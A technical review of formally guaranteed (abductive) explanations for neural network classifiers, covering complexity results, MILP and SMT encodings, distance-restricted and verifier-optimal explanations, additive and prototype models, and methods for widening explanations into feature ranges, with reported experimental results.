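Barceló and colleagues proved that a single query is coNP-complete for ReLU networks in general. The problem is hard even for very simple networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) studies whether some input within given limits produces an output within given limits, which is the type of problem a search for a counterexample has to solve. The paper corrects flaws in an earlier proof that this problem is NP-complete, and shows that it remains so even if the weights and constants take only three values (zero, one positive and one negative). The difficulty comes from the number of ReLU units. If that number is small and fixed, an algorithm can try every combination of active and inactive units and solve a linear program for each.

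An extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves that the problem stays in NP for any piecewise linear activation function. Replacing ReLU with another such function therefore keeps the problem in NP, but there is no reason to expect it to become easy.

Finding a minimum-size explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. De Palma and Urban put the practical limit at 20 to 60 ReLU units, even for explanations that hold only near the instance.

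### The 2019 experiments

Ignatiev and colleagues ran the first experiments on networks in their 2019 conference paper. They used 12 public datasets with 9 to 32 features and trained networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units. The program had 30 minutes on a laptop to explain every instance in a dataset. They compared a MILP solver with an SMT solver. The table shows averages for six of the datasets, and a dash means the program ran out of time.

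| Dataset (features) | Features kept, subset-minimal | Seconds, MILP | Seconds, SMT | Features kept, minimum-size | Seconds, minimum-size, MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian (14) | 8.79 | 0.33 | 1.38 | — | — |
| Backache (32) | 19.28 | 0.85 | 5.08 | — | — |
| Cleve (13) | 8.62 | 0.32 | 3.32 | 7.89 | 5.14 |
| Hepatitis (19) | 11.42 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 9.39 | 2.89 |
| Spect (22) | 7.31 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 6.44 | 0.67 |
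| Voting (16) | 4.56 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 3.46 | 0.25 |

The MILP solver was usually faster, and its slowest explanations took much less time. On Cleve, its slowest explanation took 0.6 seconds, while the SMT solver's slowest took a minute.

The program found minimum-size explanations for every instance in nine datasets. These explanations contained 53 per cent of the features on average, compared with 58 per cent for subset-minimal explanations on the same datasets. Ignatiev and colleagues doubted that this small reduction was worth the extra time.

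They also trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden units to tell two MNIST digits apart, such as 1 and 3. A subset-minimal explanation took 53 seconds on average and kept 64 per cent of the 784 pixels. The SMT solvers did not explain any image within an hour, and neither kind of solver found a minimum-size explanation in that time.

The MNIST explanations also depended heavily on the order in which the program tried to free pixels. When it went from the top left to the bottom right, it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. The resulting explanation is logically correct but does little to show why the image looks like a 3. Ignatiev and colleagues suggested starting with the pixels furthest from the centre or with the dark ones. They also expected newer programs for verifying networks to make the method feasible for larger networks.

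### Has the method improved since 2019?

Marques-Silva, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, wrote in 2026 that there had been "no observable improvements since then" in computing plain explanations of networks, meaning subset-minimal sets of feature values that are sufficient over the whole input space. He noted that an alternative line of research computes distance-restricted explanations, which hold only for inputs near the instance.

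Experiments by Carvalho and colleagues support him. They replaced the 2019 encoding with one that needs one variable and one constraint fewer per unit. This made preparing the constraints up to 18 per cent faster but barely changed the time per explanation. It did cut explanation times by 41 per cent with one hidden layer of 85 units, but the advantage mostly disappeared with two hidden layers.

Their results also show that explanations took longer with a second layer. The average time for Backache rose from 0.85 seconds in 2019 to 11.4 seconds, and the average for Spect rose from 0.07 to 2.6 seconds. The solver settings, hardware and treatment of whole-number features may also have differed, so the second layer may not account for the entire increase.

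A newer experiment used networks of about the same size as those from 2019. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) trained networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units on 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. The program explained all 3,755 predictions, taking an average of 0.24 seconds each. They mainly studied a different kind of explanation and did not look for the largest network the program could handle, but its speed suggests that it could have handled somewhat larger ones.

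The explanations of the networks were long, keeping 19.7 features on average, compared with 9.0 for boosted trees on the same 3,755 cases. The trees took longer to explain, however, at 1.5 seconds on average.

Researchers are still trying to speed up the plain method. *Slice and Explain* (2026) and *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) both start from the 2019 deletion algorithm.

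The best evidence against Marques-Silva's judgement comes from comparison tests by Kolárik and colleagues. They ran VeriX with the permitted change set to 100 per cent, so that free features could take any value in their range. VeriX performed well on two medical datasets with 13 and 15 features, even when the networks had 200 units per hidden layer, which makes them much larger than those of 2019. However, one of the study's two VeriX settings uses an incomplete check, so some explanations may contain redundant features. On images, VeriX mostly failed with networks of this width. The judgement of "no observable improvements" therefore seems too strong for data with a dozen or so features, but about right for images.

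### Fixing the activations

Kolárik and colleagues' own method handles deeper networks by removing most of the case distinctions. It runs the network on the instance and records which units are active. It then replaces each ReLU with the linear piece that applies to the instance, so an active unit passes on its weighted sum and an inactive one outputs zero.

In their small example, the first unit is active for the input (1, 1, 3) and the second is not. With these states fixed, class A's score becomes 2x₁ + x₃, which is never negative in the box, so the simplified network predicts A for every input there. For the input (0, 4, 0), however, the real network gives A a score of −16 and predicts B.

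The method deals with this difference by adding the fixed states to the explanation as conditions:

2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and −x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≤ 0

Every input that meets both conditions keeps the two units in their recorded states, so the original network gives the same output as the simplified one. In this example, the two conditions alone are an explanation of class A. Kolárik and colleagues prove more generally that if an explanation is correct for the simplified network, adding the conditions to it makes it correct for the original.

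Fixing activations therefore preserves the guarantee but changes what the explanation describes. A plain explanation of the instance might be "x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3". The new one describes a region through relations between features, here mainly that x₂ is at most x₁ + x₃. This region contains every input that the three plain explanations cover, and more. It leaves out some inputs that get the answer A, such as (0, 4, 3.5), because the second unit is active there.

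The deletion algorithm cannot use this shortcut to find plain explanations, because a condition such as x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃ is not a feature value. If a program deleted features from the simplified network and left out the conditions, it would incorrectly return an empty explanation for the instance (1, 1, 3).

For larger networks, the method also has to generalise from the instance. An SMT solver proves that the instance cannot get another class. The method then extracts a broader condition from the proof, as in the earlier work on "space explanations".

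Kolárik and colleagues tested several versions of the method:

- Guide-all encodes the whole network and only suggests that the solver try the recorded states first. This affects the speed of the search but not the correctness of the result.
- Fix-all fixes every unit.
- Hybrid looks for a slightly altered input that gets a different class. It leaves open the units that change state between the two inputs and fixes the rest.

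The networks had up to 14 hidden layers for MNIST, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and up to eight layers for the two medical datasets. Each layer had 50 units, and each explanation had a time limit of between 5 and 15 minutes. Without guidance or fixing, the solver never finished on networks with more than four layers. Fix-all was fastest on the medical data and traffic signs, but sometimes ran out of time on deeper networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Hybrid was usually the fastest or second-fastest version.

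On networks with one to four layers trained on heart-attack data, every region found by Guide-all lay inside the one found by Fix-all, even though one might expect fixing to make explanations narrower. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the fixed states still leave a large region, and that the simpler constraints make it easier to generalise within it. The comparison covers small networks with 13 features, so it is weak evidence about images. Explanations from the fastest way of extracting a condition usually covered only the instance itself.

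The explanations are also far too large to read. They can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX's. Fixing every unit in a network with 14 layers of 50 units adds 700 conditions, and on MNIST each condition may involve all 784 pixels. Kolárik and colleagues point out that other programs can process the formulas further, for example to show how far each pixel can darken before the guarantee stops holding. The user would then see a picture computed from the explanation instead of the explanation itself.

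This method shows that guarantees are possible for deeper networks if the explanation can be a complicated region instead of a short list of values. It doesn't compute plain explanations, so it doesn't contradict Marques-Silva's judgement.

### Smooth activations, softmax and attention

The encoding is exact only for functions made of straight pieces. These include ReLU, variants such as leaky ReLU, and max pooling, which many image networks use to take the largest of several values. Sigmoid, tanh and GELU (common in language models) are curved, so the encoding is not exact for them.

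Kolárik and colleagues propose enclosing such curves between straight lines, though their experiments used only ReLU. The solver then allows every output between the lines, including some the real unit cannot produce. A proof of sufficiency is still correct, but the solver may report false counterexamples, which would make a deletion algorithm keep redundant features. Dividing the curve into more sections tightens the enclosure, but each section adds another case.

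Attention, the mechanism that lets a language model combine information from different parts of a text, is hard to encode exactly for two reasons. First, it uses softmax in the middle of the network. The encoding can omit softmax at the end of a classifier, where only the order of the outputs matters, but here later layers depend on the exact values. Second, attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, while a linear constraint can only multiply a variable by a constant. An exact encoding would need products and exponentials, which cause the same difficulties as polynomial and Gaussian kernels.

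Even pure ReLU networks can be too large for the exact method. The networks in the November 2026 experiment by Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva had between 273 and 1,121 parameters (the weights and constants set in training). The largest 50-unit networks that Kolárik and colleagues tested had about 190,000. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2015, has about 25 million, and the language model GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion. Boumazouza and colleagues describe exact methods as intractable for a ResNet that classifies CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 by 32 pixels.

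## What is gained by weaker guarantees or specially built networks?

Exact explanations over the whole input box are infeasible to compute for most image classifiers. Some researchers have limited the guarantee to inputs close to the one they explain, which lets them handle networks with millions of parameters. Others have changed the network's structure to make the queries easier to answer.

### Explanations that hold near one input

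A distance-restricted explanation lets the free features change only a little. Let x be the instance and ε the largest permitted change. A set of features S is sufficient within ε if

class(x′) = class(x) for every input x′ such that x′ᵢ = xᵢ for each i in S, and |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for each j outside S

The explanation is minimal if removing any feature from S breaks this condition. If ε is as large as the widest feature range, the definition is the same as the ordinary one.

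The definition is closely related to robustness against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. A network is locally robust at x if no change of up to ε in each feature alters its answer, or equivalently, if the empty set is sufficient within ε. Each query of the deletion algorithm tests whether changing only the freed features, by at most ε each, can change the class, so programs that verify robustness can answer the queries directly.

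A set that is sufficient within some ε is also sufficient within any smaller one, because fewer inputs could be counterexamples. At a small enough ε, the empty set is sufficient, unless the instance lies exactly on the boundary between two classes. The linear classifier with the score −0.8 f₁ + 2 f₂ + 0.05 shows how the answer changes. For the instance f₁ = 0.0526, f₂ = 0.3, which scores 0.608, the minimal explanations are:

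| ε | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|
| Below 0.217 | The empty set |
| 0.217 to 0.76 | f₁ alone, or f₂ alone |
| Above 0.76 | f₁ alone |

With ε = 0.5, "f₂ = 0.3" is a correct minimal explanation, even though f₂ alone does not guarantee the answer over the whole box.

On images, small changes in ε can greatly change the size of an explanation and the time needed to compute it. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) explained MNIST digits with six values of ε. Raising ε from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 to 219 of the 784 pixels, and the average time from 53 to 110 seconds. The number of highlighted pixels therefore depends on the chosen ε as well as on the digit.

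The length of an explanation also depends on how robust the network is. De Palma and Urban explained how two small networks, each with two hidden layers, classified traffic signs. Explanations for the network with 50 units per layer needed 287 pixels on average, compared with 352 for the one with 10, even though they let the free pixels change twice as much for the larger network. They take this as a sign that the larger network is more robust.

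### What can a user no longer conclude?

Suppose a distance-restricted explanation of a bank's refusal lists an applicant's income and debts, and ε is 5 per cent of each feature's range. If the ages in the model run from 18 to 98, the explanation covers only applicants with the same income and debts whose age is within four years of this applicant's and whose other free features are similarly close. The user can no longer conclude that this income and these debts force a refusal regardless of age.

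A feature's absence from the explanation also guarantees less. Small changes to that feature and the other free features together cannot alter the decision, but a large change to that feature alone still might.

Yes-or-no features such as home ownership are a special problem because they cannot change by 5 per cent. If the verifier checks only legal values, freeing such a feature has no effect, so every minimal explanation leaves it out, even when the model would have approved the applicant if they had owned a home. If the verifier treats the feature as continuous, it tests values such as 0.05, which no applicant has.

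In return, the guarantee becomes much easier to prove, because fewer ReLU units can switch between active and inactive.

### VeriX and the order of the pixels

Wu and colleagues' VeriX runs the deletion algorithm with a robustness verifier instead of a general solver. It makes one verifier call per feature, or 784 for an MNIST digit. In colour images, a pixel's three colour values are usually freed or fixed together, so a 32-by-32 image takes 1,024 calls.

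VeriX estimates how sensitive the network is to each pixel, then tries to free the pixels with the lowest sensitivity scores first. Bassan and colleagues tested this kind of ordering on MNIST. Their explanations averaged 153 pixels, compared with 231 when they went through the image in its normal order.

A better ordering can make a larger difference than this. VeriX+, a successor to VeriX, ranks each pixel by how low the predicted class's score could fall if only that pixel changed. De Palma and Urban found that, on the traffic-sign network with 10 units per layer and at the same ε, switching from VeriX's order to the VeriX+ order cut the average explanation by about half, from 737 pixels to 357.

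### Explaining a smaller network first

Each verifier call takes longer on a larger network. Bassan and colleagues reduce this cost with abstraction refinement, a technique from software verification that first analyses a simplified model and adds detail only where necessary. For each feature, their program works as follows:

1. It merges units that behave similarly, which gives a smaller "abstract" network. For any input, this network outputs a range for each class score, and the range always contains the original network's score.
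2. It frees the feature and checks the abstract network. If the predicted class's lowest score is at least as high as every rival's highest score, the feature can stay free.
3. If the check fails, the program takes a counterexample and runs it through the original network. If the class really changes, the feature stays in the explanation.
4. If the class does not change, the merging may have caused the failure. The program splits some of the merged units and tries again, if necessary until it is using the original network.

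A proof about the abstract network also holds for the original, because the original scores always lie inside the ranges. If the proof fails, the original may still have the property, since the ranges also contain scores that the original network never produces.

The paper illustrates this with a network of three features and three hidden units. For the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the network predicts class 2. If features 2 and 3 are fixed and feature 1 can take any value from 0 to 1, the first two hidden units range from 3 to 5 and the third from 6 to 7. The simplified network replaces all three with a single unit that ranges from 3 to 7. Class 1 then scores between 12 and 28, and class 2 between 31 and 59. These ranges do not overlap, so features 2 and 3 are sufficient in the original network too.

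If only feature 3 is fixed, the same abstract network gives 4 to 28 for class 1 and 17 to 59 for class 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't show whether feature 3 is sufficient. Merging only the first two hidden units gives 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which don't overlap. The program has therefore proved, without analysing the full network, that feature 3 is sufficient by itself.

Bassan and colleagues started with 10 per cent of the units and added another 10 per cent at each refinement. They tested three networks. The one for MNIST has fully connected layers of 200 units. The other two, for CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs, are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. The CIFAR-10 network has more than four million parameters. The table gives average times per image, then average sizes when both programs had to stop at a time limit.

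| Dataset (pixels) | ε | Seconds, standard | Seconds, with abstraction | Time limit, seconds | Pixels kept at limit, standard | Pixels kept at limit, with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784) | 0.01 | 208 | 122 | 100 | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024) | 0.001 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 1,000 | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs (1,024) | 0.01 | 23,504 | 10,235 | 10,000 | 502 | 231 |

Abstraction cut the time by 36 to 56 per cent. It does not shorten the final explanation, because both programs reach the same one without a time limit. The explanations differed in size only because the programs had made different amounts of progress when the time limit stopped them.

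In the paper's appendix, the new method took 36 seconds per explanation on TaxiNet, a network for aircraft navigation, whereas Wu and colleagues had reported 8,815 seconds for VeriX. Most of this 247-fold difference probably comes from the verifier, the hardware or the settings, because abstraction cut the time by about half when both methods used the same verifier.

The proof that the final explanation is minimal assumes that the verifier can settle every query on the full network. Two of the three networks use the curved sigmoid function, for which a verifier has only approximate bounds, so their explanations may contain redundant pixels.

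The values of ε are also very small. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness, so the smallest possible change on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 0.004. If the CIFAR-10 network uses this scale, as is usual, the guarantee with ε = 0.001 covers no image that such a file can store except the original. Bassan and colleagues chose this value because the network was "not very robust". The experiment shows that the method can process a network of this size, but a user learns almost nothing about other photographs from the explanations.

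Explanations without a proof often failed even this easy test. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but only 25 per cent of its explanations were sufficient on MNIST, 3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 17 per cent on traffic signs.

### When the verifier cannot settle every feature

If the verifier runs out of time on a feature, De Palma and Urban let that feature vary in later queries. Their formal definition of these "verifier-optimal" explanations divides the features into three sets: R, which the explanation leaves free, C, for which the verifier finds counterexamples, and U, which it cannot decide. The sets have to meet three conditions:

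- The verifier proves that changing the features in R cannot alter the class, and it cannot prove this for R plus any other feature.
- When the features in R and U all vary, the verifier reaches no answer.
- When the features in R and U vary together with any one feature from C, the verifier finds a counterexample.

The explanation consists of C and U. If the verifier can answer every query, U is empty and the definition matches that of an ordinary minimal explanation.

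If U is not empty, the explanation may not need every feature in C, because the counterexample for a feature may rely on changes to features in U, which the explanation holds fixed. The counterexample then shows only that the feature can help to change the class, which is a weaker guarantee than minimality.

The paper's program, FaVeX, also speeds up the search. It first tries to free large groups of pixels at once, halving a group whenever the verifier fails to confirm that it can be freed. Once it fails on a single pixel, it goes through the remaining pixels one by one. To find counterexamples quickly, it starts from the altered image that came closest to changing the class in the previous query, and varies only the newly freed pixels. It can also reuse the cases into which the verifier divided an earlier query.

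These changes made explanations much faster to compute on small networks. For a CIFAR-10 network with two layers of 50 units, the average time fell from 468 seconds with one call per pixel to 14 seconds with FaVeX, and the average explanation still had 204 pixels.

The table compares the standard and verifier-optimal definitions on the largest network tested, which has seven layers, about 230,000 ReLU units and 17 million parameters. Both runs used FaVeX with a limit of 60 seconds per query, and the averages come from only three images per dataset.

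| Dataset (ε) | Definition | Pixels kept | Pixels with a counterexample | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.25) | Standard | 452 | 0 | 239 |
| MNIST (0.25) | Verifier-optimal | 457 | 207 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10 (0.063) | Standard | 731 | 0 | 425 |
| CIFAR-10 (0.063) | Verifier-optimal | 733 | 467 | 109 |

Under the standard definition, the program spent hours on each image without finding any counterexamples, so a user could not tell whether any of the 731 pixels mattered. Under the new definition, it took about a quarter to a third of the time and found counterexamples for hundreds of pixels, because letting the undecided pixels vary gives the verifier a larger region to search.

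De Palma and Urban put the running time at around an hour per image for networks with tens of millions of parameters that have been trained for verifiability. This training rewards a network for keeping its answer under every small change to the input, which also makes it easier to prove that the answer stays the same. On CIFAR-10, the free pixels could change 63 times as much as in the abstraction experiment. An ordinary network of the same size would probably leave many more pixels undecided at this ε.

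The explanations are still long, at 58 per cent of the pixels for MNIST and 72 per cent for CIFAR-10. Fewer pixels have counterexamples, but those pixels alone are not a sufficient explanation.

### One small network per feature

A neural additive model adds up the outputs of small networks, one for each feature:

score = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

Each feature's network g can be a complicated curve, but it depends only on that feature. The lowest possible score is therefore the sum of the lowest outputs of the free features' networks and the actual outputs of the fixed features' networks.

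In a linear model, each feature's lowest contribution is at one end of its range. In an additive model it can be anywhere in the range, so a verifier has to search for it. In their 2026 paper on additive models, Bassan and colleagues find it by bisection. The program starts with a lower and an upper limit for the lowest contribution. It uses the verifier to check whether the contribution always stays above the midpoint, then moves one of the limits to the midpoint, depending on the result. It can stop before finding the exact value, once it is clear which features could lower the score most. In practice, three verifier calls per feature were often enough.

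The program then looks for the shortest sufficient list of features, taken in this order from the most influential. If a list is sufficient, every longer one is too, so bisection works here as well. For 30 features, it needs about five queries on the whole model, compared with 30 for the deletion algorithm. The result is a minimum-size explanation because a sufficient set stays sufficient when any of its features is replaced with a more influential one.

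The total number of queries is logarithmic only if the computer processes all the features' networks in parallel. On a single processor, the ranking step still takes longer as the number of features grows. Each query is also hard in the worst case. Bassan and colleagues prove that even a single-input network can encode difficult logic problems by treating that input's binary digits as separate yes-or-no variables. The method is fast because the networks are small, with hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units in the experiments.

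The tests used three datasets with 20 to 30 features. For comparison, the researchers ran the deletion algorithm, starting with the features to which the model was least sensitive. All runs had a limit of 600 seconds.

| Dataset (features) | ε | Features kept, new method | Features kept, deletion | Seconds, new method | Seconds, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer (30) | 0.01 | 4.0 | 16.3 | 36 | 637 |
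| Credit (20) | 0.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 133 | 408 |
| FICO HELOC (23) | 0.5 | 5.6 | 9.5 | 318 | 250 |

On Breast Cancer, the deletion algorithm's average time is above the limit, so it probably ran out of time on most instances. If so, the 16.3 features are an unfinished result, and the comparison exaggerates the benefit of minimum size. On Credit, the two methods gave explanations of almost the same length. On FICO HELOC, a creditworthiness dataset, the new method was slower, but its explanations had about four fewer features.

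An explanation with four to six features is short enough to read, unlike one with hundreds of pixels. With ε = 0.5 on rescaled features, the guarantee on the two credit datasets also covers substantial changes. At ε = 0.01, too few instances in these datasets had a non-trivial explanation to calculate an average, presumably because the empty set was usually sufficient.

People normally interpret an additive model by plotting each feature's curve from sampled points. Bassan and colleagues tested whether sampling could replace the verifier, using 1,000 evenly spaced points per curve. Sampling took five to seven seconds, but the verifier could confirm only 31 per cent of the resulting explanations on Credit and 25 per cent on FICO HELOC. A plot can miss a narrow dip that is deep enough to change the decision.

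### Explanations in terms of prototypes

Even a short list of pixels may mean little to a person. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) compute explanations from a network's internal features instead of pixels. Their networks compare parts of an image with "prototypes", parts of training images that the network has learned to treat as typical of a class. For each prototype, the network computes the highest similarity to any part of the image, and a linear layer turns these similarities into class scores.

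Such networks usually explain a decision by showing the prototypes with the highest similarities, often ten of them. The paper gives an example with two kinds of penguin and five prototypes:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
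| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor penguin scores 47 and the royal penguin 115, so the network predicts "royal". The usual explanation would be the royal beak, which has the highest similarity. But another image could have the same similarity to the royal beak, and similarities of 6 to the emperor beak and 7 to the neck patch. The emperor penguin would then score higher, 137 to 115.

To get a guarantee, the program adds prototypes in order of similarity and assumes that every other similarity lies between zero and the lowest one on the list. Once the neck patch is added, each of the three remaining similarities is at most 3. Even in the worst case for the royal penguin, it scores 95 and the emperor penguin scores 81, so the royal beak and the neck patch are sufficient together. The neck patch is evidence against the answer, but the explanation needs it to limit the other evidence against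 the answer.

This check needs no solver because the last layer is linear, so the program can set each similarity to the end of its range that most favours the rival class. Soria and colleagues also developed a method that uses distances. The distances between prototypes are fixed, so the program can use the distance from part of the image to one prototype to calculate limits on that part's distance from every other prototype.

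On every dataset except MNIST, the guarantees needed more than ten prototypes on average. The first method needed 9 for MNIST, 25 for car models, 41 for CIFAR-10, 239 for bird species and 897 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The explanations people normally see from these networks are therefore mostly insufficient. The distance method gave much smaller explanations on CIFAR-10, with 8.7 pairs of an image part and a prototype, but needed more than 10,000 pairs for the birds.

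Wrong predictions had much longer explanations. For misclassified birds, the distance method had to include all 98,000 possible pairs, compared with an average of 671 for correct predictions. An unusually long explanation could therefore signal an unreliable prediction, even if nobody reads the explanation.

These explanations cover any image whose internal features meet the stated conditions, however much its pixels differ. However, a person cannot tell by looking at a new image whether it meets these conditions, because only the network can compute the similarities. The paper also supplies names such as "royal beak" for its example, but the prototypes the network learns have no names and may not match anything a person would recognise.

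### Does an easier model cost accuracy?

The distance-restricted methods can explain an existing network, so they need not affect its accuracy, but training a network for verifiability usually lowers it. On CIFAR-10, networks trained to be provably robust to changes of 2/255, like the one in the FaVeX tests, classify about 80 per cent of test images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent.

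The additive models were right on 97.4 per cent of cases for Breast Cancer, 94.9 per cent for Credit and 69.0 per cent for FICO HELOC. Finding out whether the additive structure reduced accuracy would take a comparison with unrestricted networks on the same data. Accuracy may have been lowest on FICO HELOC simply because creditworthiness is hard to predict from its 23 features.

Additive models cannot learn some simple patterns, such as one where the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds. The two "yes" cases would need positive scores and the two "no" cases negative ones, but in an additive model both pairs of scores have the same sum. If the data contain strong interactions of this kind, the model will give short, provable explanations of wrong answers. A bank can check for this before choosing the model by training an unrestricted network or a boosted tree on the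 same records and comparing the error rates.

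## How can an explanation give ranges, and how are they computed?

Rocha Filho and colleagues' third proposal was to let an explanation give a range of values for each feature, because exact values cover very few inputs. For example, an explanation that lists a height of 1.82 metres and a weight of 90 kilograms guarantees nothing about a person 1.81 metres tall. Researchers have since computed ranges for linear classifiers, tree ensembles and small neural networks. Computing correct ranges only takes more queries of the kind the deletion algorithm already makes, but finding the widest possible ranges is harder.

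### What counts as a range explanation?

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, give each listed feature j a set Eⱼ of allowed values, which must include the instance's own value. If v is the instance, the explanation is sufficient when

class(x) = class(v) for every input x in the box such that xⱼ ∈ Eⱼ for each listed feature j

Eⱼ is an interval for a numeric feature such as height, and a list of permitted values for a categorical feature such as colour. If every Eⱼ contains only the instance's own value, this reduces to the ordinary definition of a sufficient explanation.

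One of the paper's examples is a classifier that predicts accident risk from a driver's age group and car colour. It predicts no risk for adults. For young adults and seniors, it predicts a risk if the car is red, blue, green or black. For a young adult with a red car, the exact-value explanation is "young adult, red". The range explanation is "young adult or senior; red, blue, green or black", which in this case is the classifier's whole rule for predicting a risk.

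Ranges are maximal if adding any value to any one of them would let in an input with a different class. Testing one feature at a time is enough, because if widening one range lets in a counterexample, widening others too cannot remove it.

### Why is there no single widest answer?

Widening one feature's range can limit how far another's can be widened. For example, with the linear classifier score −0.8 f₁ + 2 f₂ + 0.05, the instance f₁ = 0.0526, f₂ = 0.3 has only one minimal explanation with exact values, f₁ = 0.0526. If f₂ is free, its worst value is 0, and the score then stays positive as long as f₁ is below 0.0625. The explanation therefore widens to that range, which covers 6.25 per cent of the input box.

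An explanation that also sets a lower limit on f₂ can allow a much wider range for f₁. If f₂ is at least b, then f₁ can take any value below 0.0625 + 2.5b. The limit b can be anything from 0 to 0.3, since the range for f₂ has to include the instance's value.

| Range of f₁ | Range of f₂ | Share of the box covered |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0625 | Any value | 6.25% |
| Below 0.3125 | 0.1 or more | 28.1% |
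| Below 0.5625 | 0.2 or more | 45.0% |
| Below 0.8125 | 0.3 or more | 56.9% |

All four explanations are maximal, and so are infinitely many others between them. The one with the fewest features covers the least, while the one with the widest coverage lists both features and covers nine times as much, so minimizing features and maximizing coverage are different goals. No rectangular explanation of this instance can cover more than 56.9 per cent of the box, although the classifier outputs +1 on 82.4 per cent of it, because the boundary slopes and a rectangle cannot follow it.

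The formal definition in the 2023 paper would exclude the last three rows, because it requires the listed features to be a minimal explanation when they have exact values, and here f₁ is enough by itself. Izza and colleagues chose to start from a minimal explanation because it is efficient. They add that a program could also start from all the features, and that the features left with limited ranges would then form a minimal explanation. This is not always true. In the example, a program that starts with both features and widens f₁ first arrives at the last row, where f₂ stays in the explanation even though the exact value of f₁ makes it unnecessary.

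### Widening in small steps

The 2023 method widens the features of a minimal explanation one after another. For a category, it tries adding each of the other values and keeps those that leave the explanation sufficient. For a number, it works as follows:

1. Check whether the upper limit can go straight to the top of the feature's range.
2. If it cannot, raise the limit by a small step δ and repeat the entailment query for the whole widened range.
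3. Continue until a query fails, then go back one step.
4. Do the same for the lower limit, in the other direction.

The paper illustrates this with a classifier that grades students on a quiz, an exam, homework and an optional project, each marked from 0 to 10. The final score is the higher of the project mark and 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B.

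A student with marks of 5, 10, 5 and 8 gets a B, and one minimal explanation is "quiz = 5, project = 8". With δ = 0.2, the method widens these values to ranges of 0 to 6.6 for the quiz and 7 to 8.8 for the project. The true upper limits are just below 6.67 and 9.

The width of the range depends on the step size δ. With δ = 2, the first step would raise the quiz mark to 7, which could earn an A, so the upper limit would stay at 5. With δ = 0.001, the limit would reach 6.666, but this would take more than 1,600 queries. Large steps make the ranges narrower than necessary, but the ranges are still correct because the solver checks each widened range as a whole.

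Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026) criticise this trade-off between speed and width in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*. The 2023 paper already mentions binary search as a remedy. If a range is too wide, every wider one is too, so the program can keep halving the interval that contains the true limit. For the quiz mark, 13 queries would be enough for a precision of 0.001.

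### Onestep: one optimisation for each limit

The method that the 2026 paper calls Onestep asks the solver directly for the nearest value at which the prediction can change. To find the upper limit of feature i, the solver minimises fᵢ subject to these constraints:

- fᵢ lies between the instance's value and the top of its range
- listed features that already have ranges stay within them
- listed features still waiting for a range keep their exact values
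- unlisted features can take any value in the box
- the classifier gives a different answer

If no input meets these constraints, the upper limit is the top of the range. Otherwise the solver returns the smallest value t at which a counterexample exists, and the upper limit becomes t − ε for a small positive ε. For the lower limit, the solver maximises fᵢ below the instance's value, and the program adds ε to the result.

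The range must stop short of t by a tolerance ε because the prediction can already change at t itself. In the linear example, the solver returns t = 0.0625 for f₁, so with ε = 0.001 the range ends at 0.0615. If subtracting ε would take the limit below the instance's own value, the program uses the instance's value instead. Each range can therefore lose up to ε at either end, so the result is maximal only to within ε.

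Onestep needs two optimisations per listed feature, whatever precision the user wants. Explaining an abstention takes up to four per feature, because the score can leave the abstention band at either threshold and the nearer counterexample sets the limit. The paper's tests on twelve datasets compare Onestep with a second new method, but not with stepwise widening or binary search, so they do not measure how much time Onestep saves over those two.

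For a linear classifier, the program can compute the limits without a solver. The spare score is the lowest possible score under the current explanation minus the threshold. A feature with weight w can move by up to the spare score divided by |w| in the direction that lowers the score. With f₁ fixed at 0.0526, the spare score is 0.0079. Dividing by 0.8, the size of f₁'s weight, gives 0.0099, so f₁ can rise to 0.0625.

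This calculation also shows Onestep's main weakness, which is that the first feature leaves almost no spare score for the others. No listed feature in a minimal explanation can become completely free, so the first one always uses up the spare score, except for a small remainder due to ε, before it reaches the harmful end of its range. Later features can widen in the harmless direction but hardly at all in the harmful one.

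In the paper's Iris example, a linear support vector machine classifies a flower with a sepal width of 3.4, a petal length of 1.4 and a petal width of 0.3 as setosa. Onestep returns ranges of 2.51 to 4.40 for sepal width, 1.00 to 1.40 for petal length and 0.10 to 0.30 for petal width. The upper limits of both petal ranges are the flower's own measurements. In an example with wine data, one range both starts and ends at 0.34.

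### Twostep: sharing the room

Twostep, the second new method, goes through the features twice. In the first pass, it finds the same limits as Onestep but widens each feature's range only a fraction p of the way from the instance's value to each limit. In the second, it widens each range as far as possible. With p = 1, the first pass would already give the Onestep result. The paper tests p = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

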